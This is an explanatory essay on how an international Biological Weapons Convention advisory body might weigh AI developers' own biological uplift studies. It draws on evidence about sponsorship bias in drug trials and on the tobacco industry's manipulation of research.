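# How much weight an international review should give AI developers' own biological risk studies

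## Uplift studies, the treaty review and what developers stand to gain

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain biology and help people plan laboratory work. In principle, they could give the same help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The companies that build the models, usually called developers, run many of the studies of how much help such a person would get. They also have a financial interest in the results, which affect which models they may sell and what protections they must pay for.

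Governments are negotiating over a scientific advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. If they create it, its members will eventually have to decide how far to believe a company's study of its own model's biological risks. They could reject the study, but they would then lose work by the people with the fullest access to the model.

### What an uplift study measures

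Suppose a researcher asks 100 biology students to each write a plan for the same harmless, routine laboratory procedure. The researcher randomly splits them into two groups of fifty. One group may use internet search and an AI model, and the other may use only internet search. Graders who don't know which students had the model score each plan from 0 to 10. If the students with the model average 6 and the others average 5, the uplift is one point.

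An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the name is slightly unfortunate, since some of these experiments find no improvement.

The number of participants matters a great deal. If the marks within each group have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval around that one-point uplift runs from about 0.2 to 1.8 with fifty students in each group, and from about −0.9 to 2.9 with ten. Because the second range includes zero, the researcher has to report a null result, meaning no clear difference between the groups, even though the model is equally helpful in both cases. A null result doesn't prove that there is no uplift, and a small enough study will produce one most of the time unless the effect is very large.

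Uplift studies vary widely in size. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such studies or were running them in the summer of 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them mainly about biology or biological risk. The smallest of the 16 had fewer than 20 participants, the largest had nearly 5,000, and the median was 110.

Developers use two other kinds of test that people sometimes confuse with uplift studies. In a benchmark test, the tester gives the model a fixed set of questions and marks its answers against a key. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but it doesn't involve a human user. A model may be able to give the right answer even though a beginner wouldn't know what to ask or couldn't carry out the advice. In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours trying to get dangerous help from the model and then judge how worrying that help was. This involves people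 but usually has no comparison group, so it doesn't show what the same person could have done with a search engine. Paskov and colleagues criticise both methods, saying that benchmarks alone predict real-world effects poorly and that red-teaming often lacks the controlled structure needed for a causal estimate.

Uplift studies have some problems that even a scrupulous researcher with no stake in the outcome would face. The developer may update the model partway through, so that early and late participants use different versions. People in the comparison group may use AI anyway, since it now comes built into everyday software, and this makes the uplift look smaller than it is.

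### A treaty without verification

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. About 189 states have joined it, according to Fakti.bg's *The New Danger*, a news article of November 2026. It has no formal verification arrangements, so no standing body checks whether members comply. In the 1990s, states began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the convention, but the talks stopped in 2001, according to Richard Guthrie's daily reports on the current negotiations, CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

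Those negotiations go back to 2022, when the treaty's Ninth Review Conference (member states hold one roughly every five years) set up a Working Group to strengthen the Convention. The conference asked the group, among other things, to recommend a mechanism for reviewing developments in science and technology and advising states on them. AI is now part of that subject. The Working Group's chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened the August 2026 session by citing reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that any new measures must cover AI-enabled risks.

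The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposes an Advisory Mechanism with two standing bodies. Every member state could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would write a broad annual review of the topics states assign. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would consider that review and prepare findings and recommendations. For questions that need specialists, states could also approve temporary working groups of up to 15 people, each with a narrow mandate. The chair of each group could invite more experts from universities, industry and elsewhere. Uplift studies seem well suited to one of these groups.

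The model for much of this is the Scientific Advisory Board that serves the chemical weapons treaty. Meyer based his proposal for the Mechanism's reporting powers on that board, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). The board also has 25 members, who serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments, as the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), noted after a meeting it held alongside the August session.

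The proposed powers are modest. The 2025 draft limits the Mechanism to "advisory and consultative functions" and rules out any authority over policy. It gives the experts no laboratory in which to repeat an experiment and no power to demand data from a company. The draft does propose an international laboratory network, but as a separate scheme for sharing equipment and training among states. The Review Group would meet for four days a year and the Reporting Committee for six, supported by three extra staff in the treaty's secretariat. The members would therefore rely on other people's research, and if a developer's study left something out, they could request the missing information but not require it.

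States kept revising the text after that, and the secretariat circulated a seventh revision of the 2026 draft on 27 August. The changes that CBW Events reported from the August session concern appointments, deadlines and reporting lines. None would add a laboratory or a right to company records. Some delegations had wanted the experts' reports to go only to the Review Conference, which meets every five years. The British delegate objected, in the United Nations transcript of 18 August, that saving up five annual reports would seriously undermine the advice. States then agreed that the Review Group would report every year, which matters for a subject that moves as quickly as AI, with a compilation for each Review Conference.

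Delegations have not settled what consensus means. In the 2025 draft, the Mechanism's bodies adopt their reports by consensus, "including different and any minority views". Some delegations pressed for consensus reports again in February 2026, though many of them accepted that such a report could set out all the experts' divergent views, which CBW Events called a "some say this, some say that" format. Speakers at UNIDIR's meeting thought recording dissent was often the more useful outcome. But Meyer set aside the wider question of consensus at the August session. According to the United Nations transcript, delegates at the closing meeting could agree on two paragraphs about the Mechanism only by leaving the words "by consensus" in brackets.

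The provision for minority views matters because experts will probably disagree about how far to trust a company's experiment. If the provision remains, a divided committee can tell governments that it is divided, and why. Under a stricter rule, a single member could keep a finding out of the report.

As of early December 2026, the Mechanism does not exist. The Working Group's last session is due in Geneva from 7 to 11 December, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' meeting page, *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. At the end of August, the secretariat calculated that delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft, formally or informally. That figure slightly overstates progress, because all the agreement is provisional until states accept the whole document, and the unresolved passages include some of the hardest. Ambassador Leonardo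 Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates that he was optimistic but that without a deal in December the whole process "risks imploding". A deal would only produce a recommendation, and the Mechanism would still have to be established by the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027 on dates that states have yet to choose, or by a special conference before it.

### What a developer would like the answer to be

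The obvious worry about a developer's own study is that it will understate the risk. A model's release increasingly depends on evaluations. Paskov and colleagues list the rules involved: the EU's AI Act mandates evaluations of the most advanced models, laws in California and New York require public reporting of safety evaluations, and developers have adopted their own policies that tie safeguards to test results. Those policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards are required. The developer chooses the threshold, often runs the study, and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

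A low result lets the company release the model with ordinary protections. After a high result, it may have to tighten security around the model, screen users, or add filters that block dangerous biology. These measures cost money and can delay a launch. Filters also tend to block some harmless biology, which annoys scientists who pay for the model. A company that wanted a low result could get one without falsifying anything, by recruiting too few people, as in the example above, or giving them too little practice with the model. It could also put little effort into elicitation, the prompting, tools and training that draw out a model's best performance.

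Developers have reasons to want a high number too. A model that lets beginners plan experiments like trained biologists is worth a good deal to a drug company, so a finding that alarms a regulator can help sell the model. High results can also support rules that burden competitors more. A large firm can spread the cost of a mandatory safety programme over many customers, while a small one may not be able to afford it.

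Publishers of open-weight models are in a harder position still, because they release a model's trained parameters for anyone to download and then can't monitor how people use it or shut off a suspicious account. A law that made such monitoring a condition of release would be an expense for companies that sell access through their own servers, but it would come close to a ban on open-weight publishing. Evidence that models give dangerous uplift is therefore commercially useful to companies that sell access, whether or not anyone there thinks of it that way.

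The argument for this second incentive shows that developers could benefit from exaggerating a danger, but not that any has done so. The incentive toward low results is better supported, because statutes and the companies' own policies link evaluations to release. Even so, not every developer always wants a low result. One whose model is just under a threshold has a strong reason to keep it there. Another may have already paid for the stronger safeguards, in which case a high result does it little harm and may even justify the expense.

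A developer can also want to report both a large uplift and a small one. Suppose it tests a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and reports a large uplift. It then tests the version on sale and reports hardly any. Together, the results make the model look powerful and its safeguards look excellent. Both findings may also be true, which is part of why the reviewer's job is awkward.

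How a reviewer should adjust a developer's result depends on which way the company could have tilted it. Suppose there is no sampling error, a developer reports an uplift of one point, and a reviewer thinks the company could have tilted the figure by up to half a point. If the company could only have lowered the figure, the true value lies between 1 and 1.5, and the reviewer should raise the estimate. If the company could have tilted it either way, the range is 0.5 to 1.5, and without further evidence the reviewer has no reason to move the estimate but should be less sure of it. To do better, someone has to work out what the company stood to gain from that result.

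### Whose interest, and is the study any good?

A conflict of interest is a stake, usually financial, that could influence someone's judgment. Arguments about conflicts of interest in science often fail to distinguish whether the person assessing the evidence has a conflict, whether the study's author has one, and whether the study is sound.

A conflict of interest on the review committee, a conflict of interest among the researchers and a badly run study are separate problems, and each can occur without the others. A committee member who owns shares in a developer has a conflict when reading a university experiment in which the developer had no part, though the study may be excellent. If the committee has no ties to anyone but the developer's own staff ran the experiment, the researchers have the conflict. A university team with nothing to gain might recruit twelve people, fail to notice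 half the comparison group using a chatbot on their phones, and report no uplift. That result would be close to worthless even though nobody had a conflict of interest.

A remedy for one problem doesn't fix the others. Asking the shareholder to leave the room, for example, doesn't correct a contaminated comparison group. The conflict-of-interest rules in the 2025 draft apply to the Mechanism's own members, but leave open how those members should treat a study whose author has a stake.

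A reader who can inspect a single study in full can judge it almost entirely on its soundness, whoever ran it. That is not enough when the developer controls which studies anyone gets to see. A developer might run five honest experiments on the same model, each with fifty people a side as in the opening example, and publish only the one with the lowest uplift. The results of such experiments vary by chance around the true uplift with a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the lowest of five will fall, on average, nearly half a point below it. A true uplift of one point would typically appear as a little over half a point. A reviewer who checked the published experiment line by line would find nothing wrong with it, because all five are sound.

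Three of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were not expected to be published, for proprietary or security reasons. This isn't evidence of cherry-picking, because there are good grounds for keeping some biological results private, and only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company. But Paskov and colleagues also found that published results often omit key details of method for safety reasons. The proposed Mechanism would have no power to ask for those details, or for the other four experiments. Without them, its members can't fully settle whether a study is sound, so what the author stood to gain becomes part of their evidence.

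## Comparisons of industry-funded and independent drug trials

Medicine has far more evidence than AI on how a sponsor's interest affects a study's results. There are thousands of drug trials to compare, and different funders have often tested the same drugs. Researchers most often find sponsorship bias, the tendency of studies to favour whoever paid for them. Estimates of its size depend a good deal on the method, and a few careful comparisons have found no bias.

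### How often the sponsor wins

Bekelman, Li and Gross (2003), in *Scope and impact of financial conflicts of interest in biomedical research*, pooled eight articles that together evaluated 1,140 studies. The odds of a pro-industry conclusion were 3.6 times as high when industry sponsored the work (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 4.91). In a review of drug studies published in the *BMJ* the same year, Lexchin and colleagues combined 18 comparisons and found that the odds of an outcome favouring the sponsor were 4.05 times as high when industry sponsored the study (2.98 to 5.51).

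The usual reference today is a larger review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), published by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. It covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51).

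Much of the gap between those figures and the much larger ones from 2003 could come from the change of scale. Suppose 70 out of 100 independent trials reach a favourable conclusion, so the odds are 70 to 30. Multiplying those odds by 3.6 gives about 89 favourable trials out of 100, which is only about 1.28 times as many. A reviewer who took an odds ratio of 3.6 to mean "3.6 times as often" would overcorrect badly.

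More recent trials look similar. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-funded trials, drawn from a sample of 600 according to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those it co-funded. Some of these drugs presumably worked, so the percentages alone don't show how much the funding contributed to the results.

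An uplift study measures a possible harm, so the evidence on drugs' side effects is a closer match than the evidence on whether drugs work, but there is much less of it. The Cochrane review could pool only four papers on harms. It estimated that sponsored studies reported reassuring safety results 1.37 times as often as other studies, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so they might report such results much more often or somewhat less often.

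The 2003 review by Lexchin and colleagues describes studies of whether a newer generation of contraceptive pills caused more blood clots than the previous one. None of the four industry-funded studies found a higher risk, but eight of the nine others did. The pooled relative risk was 1.1 in the industry-funded studies and 2.4 in the others. One class of drug can't establish a general rule about harms, but a reviewer who read only the industry-funded studies of these pills would have missed the increased risk.

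### Sponsored trials pass the usual quality checks

In medicine, reading company trials more critically and marking down the badly run ones doesn't help much, because most company trials are not badly run. Lexchin and colleagues found 13 studies that had compared the methods of industry-funded research with those of other research. None reported that the industry-funded work was worse, and four found that it was better.

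Lundh and colleagues came to much the same conclusion 14 years later. They found no difference between industry-funded and other trials in how researchers generated the random assignment, concealed it from the people enrolling patients, or followed patients up. They also found no difference in selective reporting of outcomes, as the usual tools measure it. The industry-funded trials more often had satisfactory blinding (ratio 1.25, interval 1.05 to 1.50), which means keeping patients or staff from knowing who received which treatment.

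This is the most important finding in the medical literature for anyone reviewing a developer's study. A good quality score is evidence that a trial answered its own question properly, but it is much weaker evidence that the question was fair, and it can't show whether the company ran other trials that it did not publish. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the Cochrane review, told the University of Sydney (2017) that researchers had "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases". She wanted assessment tools that take the funding source into account, a proposal that other methodologists dispute.

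If sponsored trials are as well run as independent ones and still come out better for the sponsor, this may be because companies test better drugs rather than because of bias. Distinguishing between these explanations requires examining how a sound trial could favour its sponsor, then comparing trials of the same drug.

### How a sound trial can favour its sponsor

The easiest way for a sponsor to get a favourable result is to compare its drug with a weak alternative. In a set of myeloma trials that Lexchin and colleagues discuss, 60% of the industry-sponsored trials compared the new treatment with a placebo or no treatment, while 21% of the publicly funded ones did. They also describe trials in which a company tested its antifungal drug against a rival drug taken by mouth, although doctors knew that the body absorbs the rival poorly in that form. Randomisation and blinding do not correct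 this problem, because the choice of comparison favours the sponsor even when the trial measures the difference accurately.

The choice of doses can also favor the sponsor's drug. In some of the anti-inflammatory drug trials described in the 2003 review, the two drugs were not given at equivalent doses. The sponsor's drug had the higher dose in most of those trials, which tends to make a drug look more effective.

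In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) reviewed 42 reports of head-to-head trials of newer antipsychotics, 33 of them company-sponsored. The overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug in 90% of the sponsored trials. The three drugs in the title come from different companies and can't all be better than one another, so at least some of those conclusions had to be wrong or to depend on how the companies set up the trials. Heres and colleagues identified doses, the choice of patients, the statistics and the wording of results as likely sources of bias.

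A sponsor can also choose which outcome to feature after seeing the data. Suppose a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes and the drug affects none of them. At the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Some drug trials are never published. Turner and colleagues (2008) obtained the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for each trial in the journals. The FDA, which decides whether companies may sell a drug in the United States, had judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those were published. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a form that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and only three were published as negative or questionable.

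Someone who read only the journals would therefore have seen 48 apparently positive trials out of 51, or 94%, whereas the FDA's figure was 51%. Published effect sizes were 32% larger overall than those in the FDA's files, and 11% to 69% larger for individual drugs.

Studies can go unpublished even when nobody is trying to hide the results. *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) describes a follow-up of research that US ethics boards had approved. Journals had rejected only 6 of the 124 unpublished studies, and researchers had never submitted most of them. In surveys, the most common reasons researchers gave for not publishing were negative results and a lack of interest, time or other resources. An honest company with limited staff could produce a distorted record just by writing up the interesting results first.

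Finally, a study's conclusion can be stronger than its data. Lundh and colleagues found that results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies than in others (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). Readers can catch this by relying on the results instead of the summary, so it is the least troublesome of these problems for an expert committee.

All of these have counterparts in uplift studies. A new model looks powerful if the comparison group is barred from using a search engine, but harmless if that group can use last year's model, even though both groups might be far ahead of people with no AI. A developer that scores ten stages of a task can emphasise the stage whose result suits it best. A study that finds no statistically significant uplift among twenty people can appear in a summary as evidence that the model is safe.

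### Comparing the same drugs under different funders

Most of the headline figures come from comparing one group of trials with another, and the groups differ in more than their funding. Companies may choose more promising drugs, test them against placebos more often, or recruit different patients. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, for example, reports that 85% of industry-funded trials had a positive main result, compared with 67% of other trials. The gap was smaller among trials with an active comparator (85% to 71%) and among those with a placebo or no comparator (89% to 80%), and neither of these smaller gaps was statistically significant. The choice of comparator may explain part of the overall difference, or splitting up the 37 trials without industry funding may have left too few to compare.

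Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found a better way to separate the effect of the drug from that of the funder. She collected double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics and looked for exactly the same set of drugs tested by different funders. Wyeth, for example, sold the antidepressant Effexor and paid for 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor was more effective in 12 of them. It was more effective in one of three trials of the same two drugs with other funding.

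Across Oostrom's whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial (an increase of 0.17 standard deviations on a base of 0.35). This is hard to explain innocently, because the drugs and their comparators are the same whoever sponsors the trial. The length of the trials, the doses and the patients' characteristics explained very little of the difference. The effect shrank when she added unpublished trials, and publication bias accounted for most of it.

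Preregistration, which means publishing a study's plan before its results are known, seems to have reduced the sponsorship effect. The effect was smaller after medical journals began requiring preregistration in 2005, and smaller among trials that companies had registered than among those they had not. Oostrom acknowledges that other norms were changing at the same time, so preregistration may not explain all of the reduction.

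Other careful comparisons have found much smaller differences. Naci and colleagues (2014) combined 146 industry-sponsored trials of LDL-lowering statins with 37 other trials in a network meta-analysis, which compares many treatments by linking trials that share a treatment. LDL cholesterol fell by 1.8 mg/dL more in the sponsored trials, a very small difference compared with a statin's effect, and the interval ran from about 11 mg/dL more to about 8 mg/dL less. They concluded that earlier discrepancies between the two kinds of trial came from real differences among statins and doses. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* also reports no association between industry involvement and the size of effects in cardiovascular trials, though only 12% of its trials lacked industry funding, which limits the comparison.

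The kind of outcome measured may explain some of this disagreement. Laboratories measure LDL cholesterol from a blood sample, which leaves a sponsor little room for interpretation. Clinicians measure depression and psychosis largely with rating scales, and Heres, Turner and Oostrom found large effects in psychiatry. If so, a reviewer should worry more about an uplift study in which graders mark written plans than about a wet-lab study, where participants do physical laboratory work and the procedure either succeeds or fails. But this is a conjecture, because psychiatry and cardiology differ in many other ways.

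Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, examined whether commercial funding affects trial results across medicine. They pooled studies that compare similar trials within the same meta-analysis, covering 2,725 trials, and calculated a ratio that falls below 1 if commercially funded trials exaggerate the benefit. The overall ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, so they could not show that commercial funding made a difference.

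Nejstgaard and colleagues' planned subgroup analyses are more informative. Where the underlying studies had looked only at who paid, the ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17), with no sign of exaggeration. Where they had looked at whether the funder could influence the trial, it was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), an average exaggeration of 12%. The researchers say the result needs confirming, partly because it differs from earlier findings. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, which Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues presented to a congress on peer review, gives a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) for commercial funding. That figure came from a single dataset in a larger project and was not the project's main analysis.

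If the subgroup result holds, a reviewer should care more about who controlled a study than who paid for it. A university team that takes a developer's money but designs, analyses and publishes the experiment itself would deserve more trust than the developer's own staff. A "funded by" line would not distinguish the two. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline on reporting randomised trials, accordingly asks authors to state the funder's exact role in design, conduct, analysis and reporting.

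### When the sponsor hopes to find nothing

Reviewers cannot use any of these numbers directly to discount AI developers' results, because a developer may want to find either high or low uplift. A drug company testing whether its product works nearly always wants to find that it does, so a reviewer knows which way to correct the result.

If a drug trial loses track of its patients or measures their symptoms badly, a real benefit becomes harder to detect, and the company may lose its product. The company therefore has a commercial reason to run the trial well, which may be part of why sponsored trials do so well on quality ratings. An AI developer hoping to find low uplift has no such reason, because small samples and contaminated comparison groups make real uplift harder to detect. The finding that company drug trials are well run may therefore not apply to developers' studies.

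The closest parallel in medicine is a non-inferiority trial, in which a company tries to show that its drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. Here too, a trial that obscures a difference between the groups can help the sponsor. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* notes that industry-sponsored trials are more likely to report favourable results, particularly when they use this design. Regulators expect the company to fix the margin in advance and justify it. A developer could similarly state, before the experiment, how large an uplift would matter and how likely the study is to detect it.

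### Why regulators accept company trials anyway

Drug regulators know all this and still base their decisions mainly on trials that the manufacturer ran or paid for. If they refused to consider such trials, as some journals refuse research by tobacco companies, few others would pay for replacements. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on trial protocols, cites an estimated median cost of $21.4 million for industry-funded phase 3 trials, which are large, late-stage trials. Regulators let the company run the trial but restrict how it does so.

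In the United States, a company publicly registers a drug trial before it has any results, stating the main outcome it intends to measure. Journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005, and a 2007 law requires it for most drug trials after the earliest stage. The company also sends the FDA its protocol, the detailed plan of the trial, and the FDA can block the trial. For the most important trials, the company can ask the FDA to agree in writing that the comparator, the outcome and the statistical plan would be good enough to support approval. These steps make it much harder to pick a weak comparator or to choose the outcome after seeing the results.

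After the trials, the company has to submit all the results, including those of unsuccessful trials, and provide data on individual patients as well as its own summary. FDA inspectors visit some of the clinics and compare the submitted data with the original patient records. The US health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the agency had inspected only about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005, but a company can't be sure which sites inspectors will choose. The FDA's statisticians then rerun the main analyses, try different assumptions, and may reach a different conclusion from the company's.

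The European Medicines Agency has traditionally worked from drug companies' analyses without routinely collecting patient-level data. In 2022 it began a pilot to see what it would gain by analysing the raw data itself.

The antidepressant trials show that reviewers can assess industry-funded research well when they can demand the full record. The FDA could do so, and it judged about half of the 74 trials, including unpublished ones, to be negative or questionable. Doctors had to rely on journal reports of the same companies' trials, almost all of which described success. Like those doctors, the proposed Advisory Mechanism would be unable to demand the full record.

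Uplift studies have few of these protections. Researchers can preregister them voluntarily, but no general rule requires it, so nobody can count the studies that developers ran and didn't publish. A developer may consult outside scientists or a government AI institute about the design, but it doesn't need anyone's agreement before it starts. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself, but the Commission doesn't routinely receive every participant's scores. No inspectorate compares those scores with the original records, and outside statisticians can't redo the analysis without them. Researchers may also be unable to repeat the experiment if the company has since withdrawn the version it tested.

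A well-run uplift study has random assignment, a comparison group and blinded graders, though participants know whether they have the model. A study without these protections deserves little weight, whoever ran it. But the standard quality ratings in medicine cover much the same features, and company drug trials scored as well on them as independent trials did while still tending to favour the company.

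## Tobacco companies' research and the case for exclusion

Drug regulators supervise company research closely, but they still use it. By contrast, governments tried to shut tobacco companies out of health policy. Some scientific journals have also refused to consider the companies' research. In 2013, for example, the *BMJ* and three related journals stopped considering studies funded by the tobacco industry. If AI developers are enough like tobacco companies, the Advisory Mechanism should refuse to consider their uplift studies too.

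### Why reviews of passive smoking disagreed

In *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews of whether breathing other people's smoke causes disease. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 31 of the reviews, and 29 of those (94%) concluded that it was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 reviews (13%) reached that conclusion.

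Barnes and Bero then adjusted for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. The odds of finding no harm were 88.4 times as high for authors with industry ties (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). The share of their reviews that found no harm was about seven times the share among other authors' reviews. Even the lower bound of the interval is about four times the odds ratios reported by the early reviews of drug funding. None of the other factors, including quality, predicted a review's conclusion.

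A review article contains no new experiment, so the companies couldn't have got these results by choosing a weak comparison or a convenient dose. Authors with industry ties had much the same published studies as everyone else, but nearly always came to the opposite conclusion.

Money may not have changed anyone's mind. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), a comparison of tobacco and technology companies, reports that tobacco companies' lawyers looked for academics who already sympathised with the industry and then funded them. Whether the sympathy or the funding came first hardly matters to someone who wants to know if passive smoking is dangerous. Passive smoking is harmful, yet 94% of these reviews found no harm. If it had been harmless, the figure could have been at most 100%, so a finding of no harm from such an author was almost worthless as evidence. The two reviews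 that did find harm deserved much more attention, because each was a result against interest, meaning a finding that disadvantages the party reporting it.

### The companies' own files

Lawsuits in the United States forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. These documents proved that the companies meant to deceive, which a lopsided literature doesn't prove by itself.

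In 1954, after reports linking smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies bought full-page advertisements in more than 400 newspapers and promised to cooperate with health researchers. Abdalla and Abdalla write that the companies had already accepted the link internally. The companies also set up a research body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986, it claimed to have spent over $130 million on independent research and supported nearly 2,600 papers.

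Much of that research was sound, but most of the Council's money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually chose the projects. They refused any proposal that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive or smoking dangerous, but funded research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. The European Environment Agency likewise concludes that lawyers and executives, not scientists, controlled the design, conduct and dissemination of the industry's research. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the Council had supported.

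The companies financed a second body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, which sent some proposals to scientific reviewers and let tobacco executives approve others directly. In *Industry-funded research and conflict of interest* (1996), Barnes and Bero found that the projects executives approved were more likely to support the industry's position than those the reviewers approved, although the same companies paid for both. This fits the tentative finding from drug trials that a funder's control over a study matters more than its money.

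The industry also tried to produce particular results. In 1981, the Japanese researcher Takeshi Hirayama published a study linking passive smoking to lung cancer. *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study* (Hong and Bero, 2002) describes the companies' attempts to refute it by producing a credible alternative study.

### The campaign against a cancer study

The best-documented case is the tobacco companies' response to a study they didn't control. In 1988, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), began a large European study of lung cancer in people who had never smoked. Philip Morris feared that it would lead to new restrictions on smoking. *Tobacco industry efforts subverting International Agency for Research on Cancer's second-hand smoke study* (Ong and Glantz, 2000) uses the internal documents to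 reconstruct how the company and its competitors responded. The study cost about $2 million over ten years, and Philip Morris planned to spend that much on its response in a single year.

Four outside experts reviewed the same campaign for WHO's director-general in *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000). They found that Philip Morris had set out in 1993 to delay the study, influence the wording of its conclusions, neutralise any unwelcome results and limit their effect on governments and employers. Consultants approached the investigators, often without revealing who was paying them, and obtained confidential information about the study.

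The companies also tried to change what would count as proof. Between 1994 and 2000, apparently independent seminars in several countries promoted "Good Epidemiology Practices", according to UCSF (2001), the university where Glantz worked. Philip Morris wanted standards that would discount any relative risk of 2 or less. Most estimates for passive smoking and lung cancer are well below 2, so even a large, careful study that found such a risk would have been discounted.

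The experts concluded that none of this appears to have changed the study's results or analysis. The study, published in 1998, estimated that non-smokers whose spouses smoked had a 16% higher risk of lung cancer, which was similar to earlier findings. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 7% lower to 44% higher, so the increase was not statistically significant. The companies persuaded journalists around the world that the study had found no increased risk. The Independent reported that WHO and IARC called that interpretation "false and misleading", but British American Tobacco sent one of the articles to a newspaper in Bangladesh that refused cigarette advertisements.

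The industry had exploited a similar misreading 12 years earlier. A 1986 study of passive smoking included only 47 married non-smokers with lung cancer and estimated a relative risk of 1.1, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4. *The Times* reported it under the headline "passive smoking: no significant danger", and an industry-funded council soon took up the story. Peto and Doll (1986) replied in *Passive smoking* that the study was too small to show an effect or to rule out a substantial risk.

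A developer could misuse a small university uplift study in the same way. Excluding all research by developers would not prevent this, because the misleading claim would be about someone else's research. The Mechanism's members would have to check the study's confidence interval themselves.

### Company money inside WHO

The experts also found that tobacco companies had tried to influence WHO from within. Philip Morris executives met in Boca Raton, Florida, in 1988 and drew up a plan to "contain, neutralize, [and] reorient" the organisation's work on tobacco. The company admitted that the meeting took place but denied that its purpose was to undermine WHO, according to Swissinfo's *WHO takes on tobacco firms in battle against smoking*.

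The most instructive case for a small scientific advisory body involves pesticides. In the early 1990s, CORESTA, an industry research organisation, wanted to keep in use a group of fungicides that protect tobacco plants. It hired a former WHO pesticide official to write safety reviews, which industry scientists edited. He sent the reviews to a joint WHO and Food and Agriculture Organization panel without mentioning CORESTA. WHO then asked him to advise the panel, and CORESTA paid him nearly $100,000 over two years for that work.

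In 1993, the panel set a safe intake level for the fungicides' breakdown product that was in line with his reviews but not with US regulators' conclusions. WHO's experts couldn't establish how much he had influenced the decision, partly because the panel had recorded so little of its reasoning. They also noted that WHO was short of money, which gave its officials a reason not to ask who was paying for his help. The proposed Mechanism, with its tiny staff, could also be tempted not to ask who pays for the help it receives.

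The experts made 58 recommendations. One of the most important, according to WHO's *Tobacco control* (2001), was that WHO should formally vet prospective experts and advisers for conflicts of interest. The experts also wanted WHO to reject applicants with substantial financial ties to the tobacco industry. Even after reading the companies' files, though, they allowed an exception for anyone whose contribution was essential.

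### What Article 5.3 forbids

In 2003, WHO's member states adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. Article 5.3 requires the states that join it to protect their tobacco policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making* calls this the first provision of its kind in an international treaty.

In 2008 the member states adopted guidelines for applying Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, published in WHO's *Guidelines for implementation* (2013). The guidelines rest on the principle that the industry's interests and those of public health policy are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". Under the guidelines, governments should deal with tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and in public where possible. Governments should also reject the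 companies' offers of partnerships, voluntary codes in place of laws, and help with drafting legislation.

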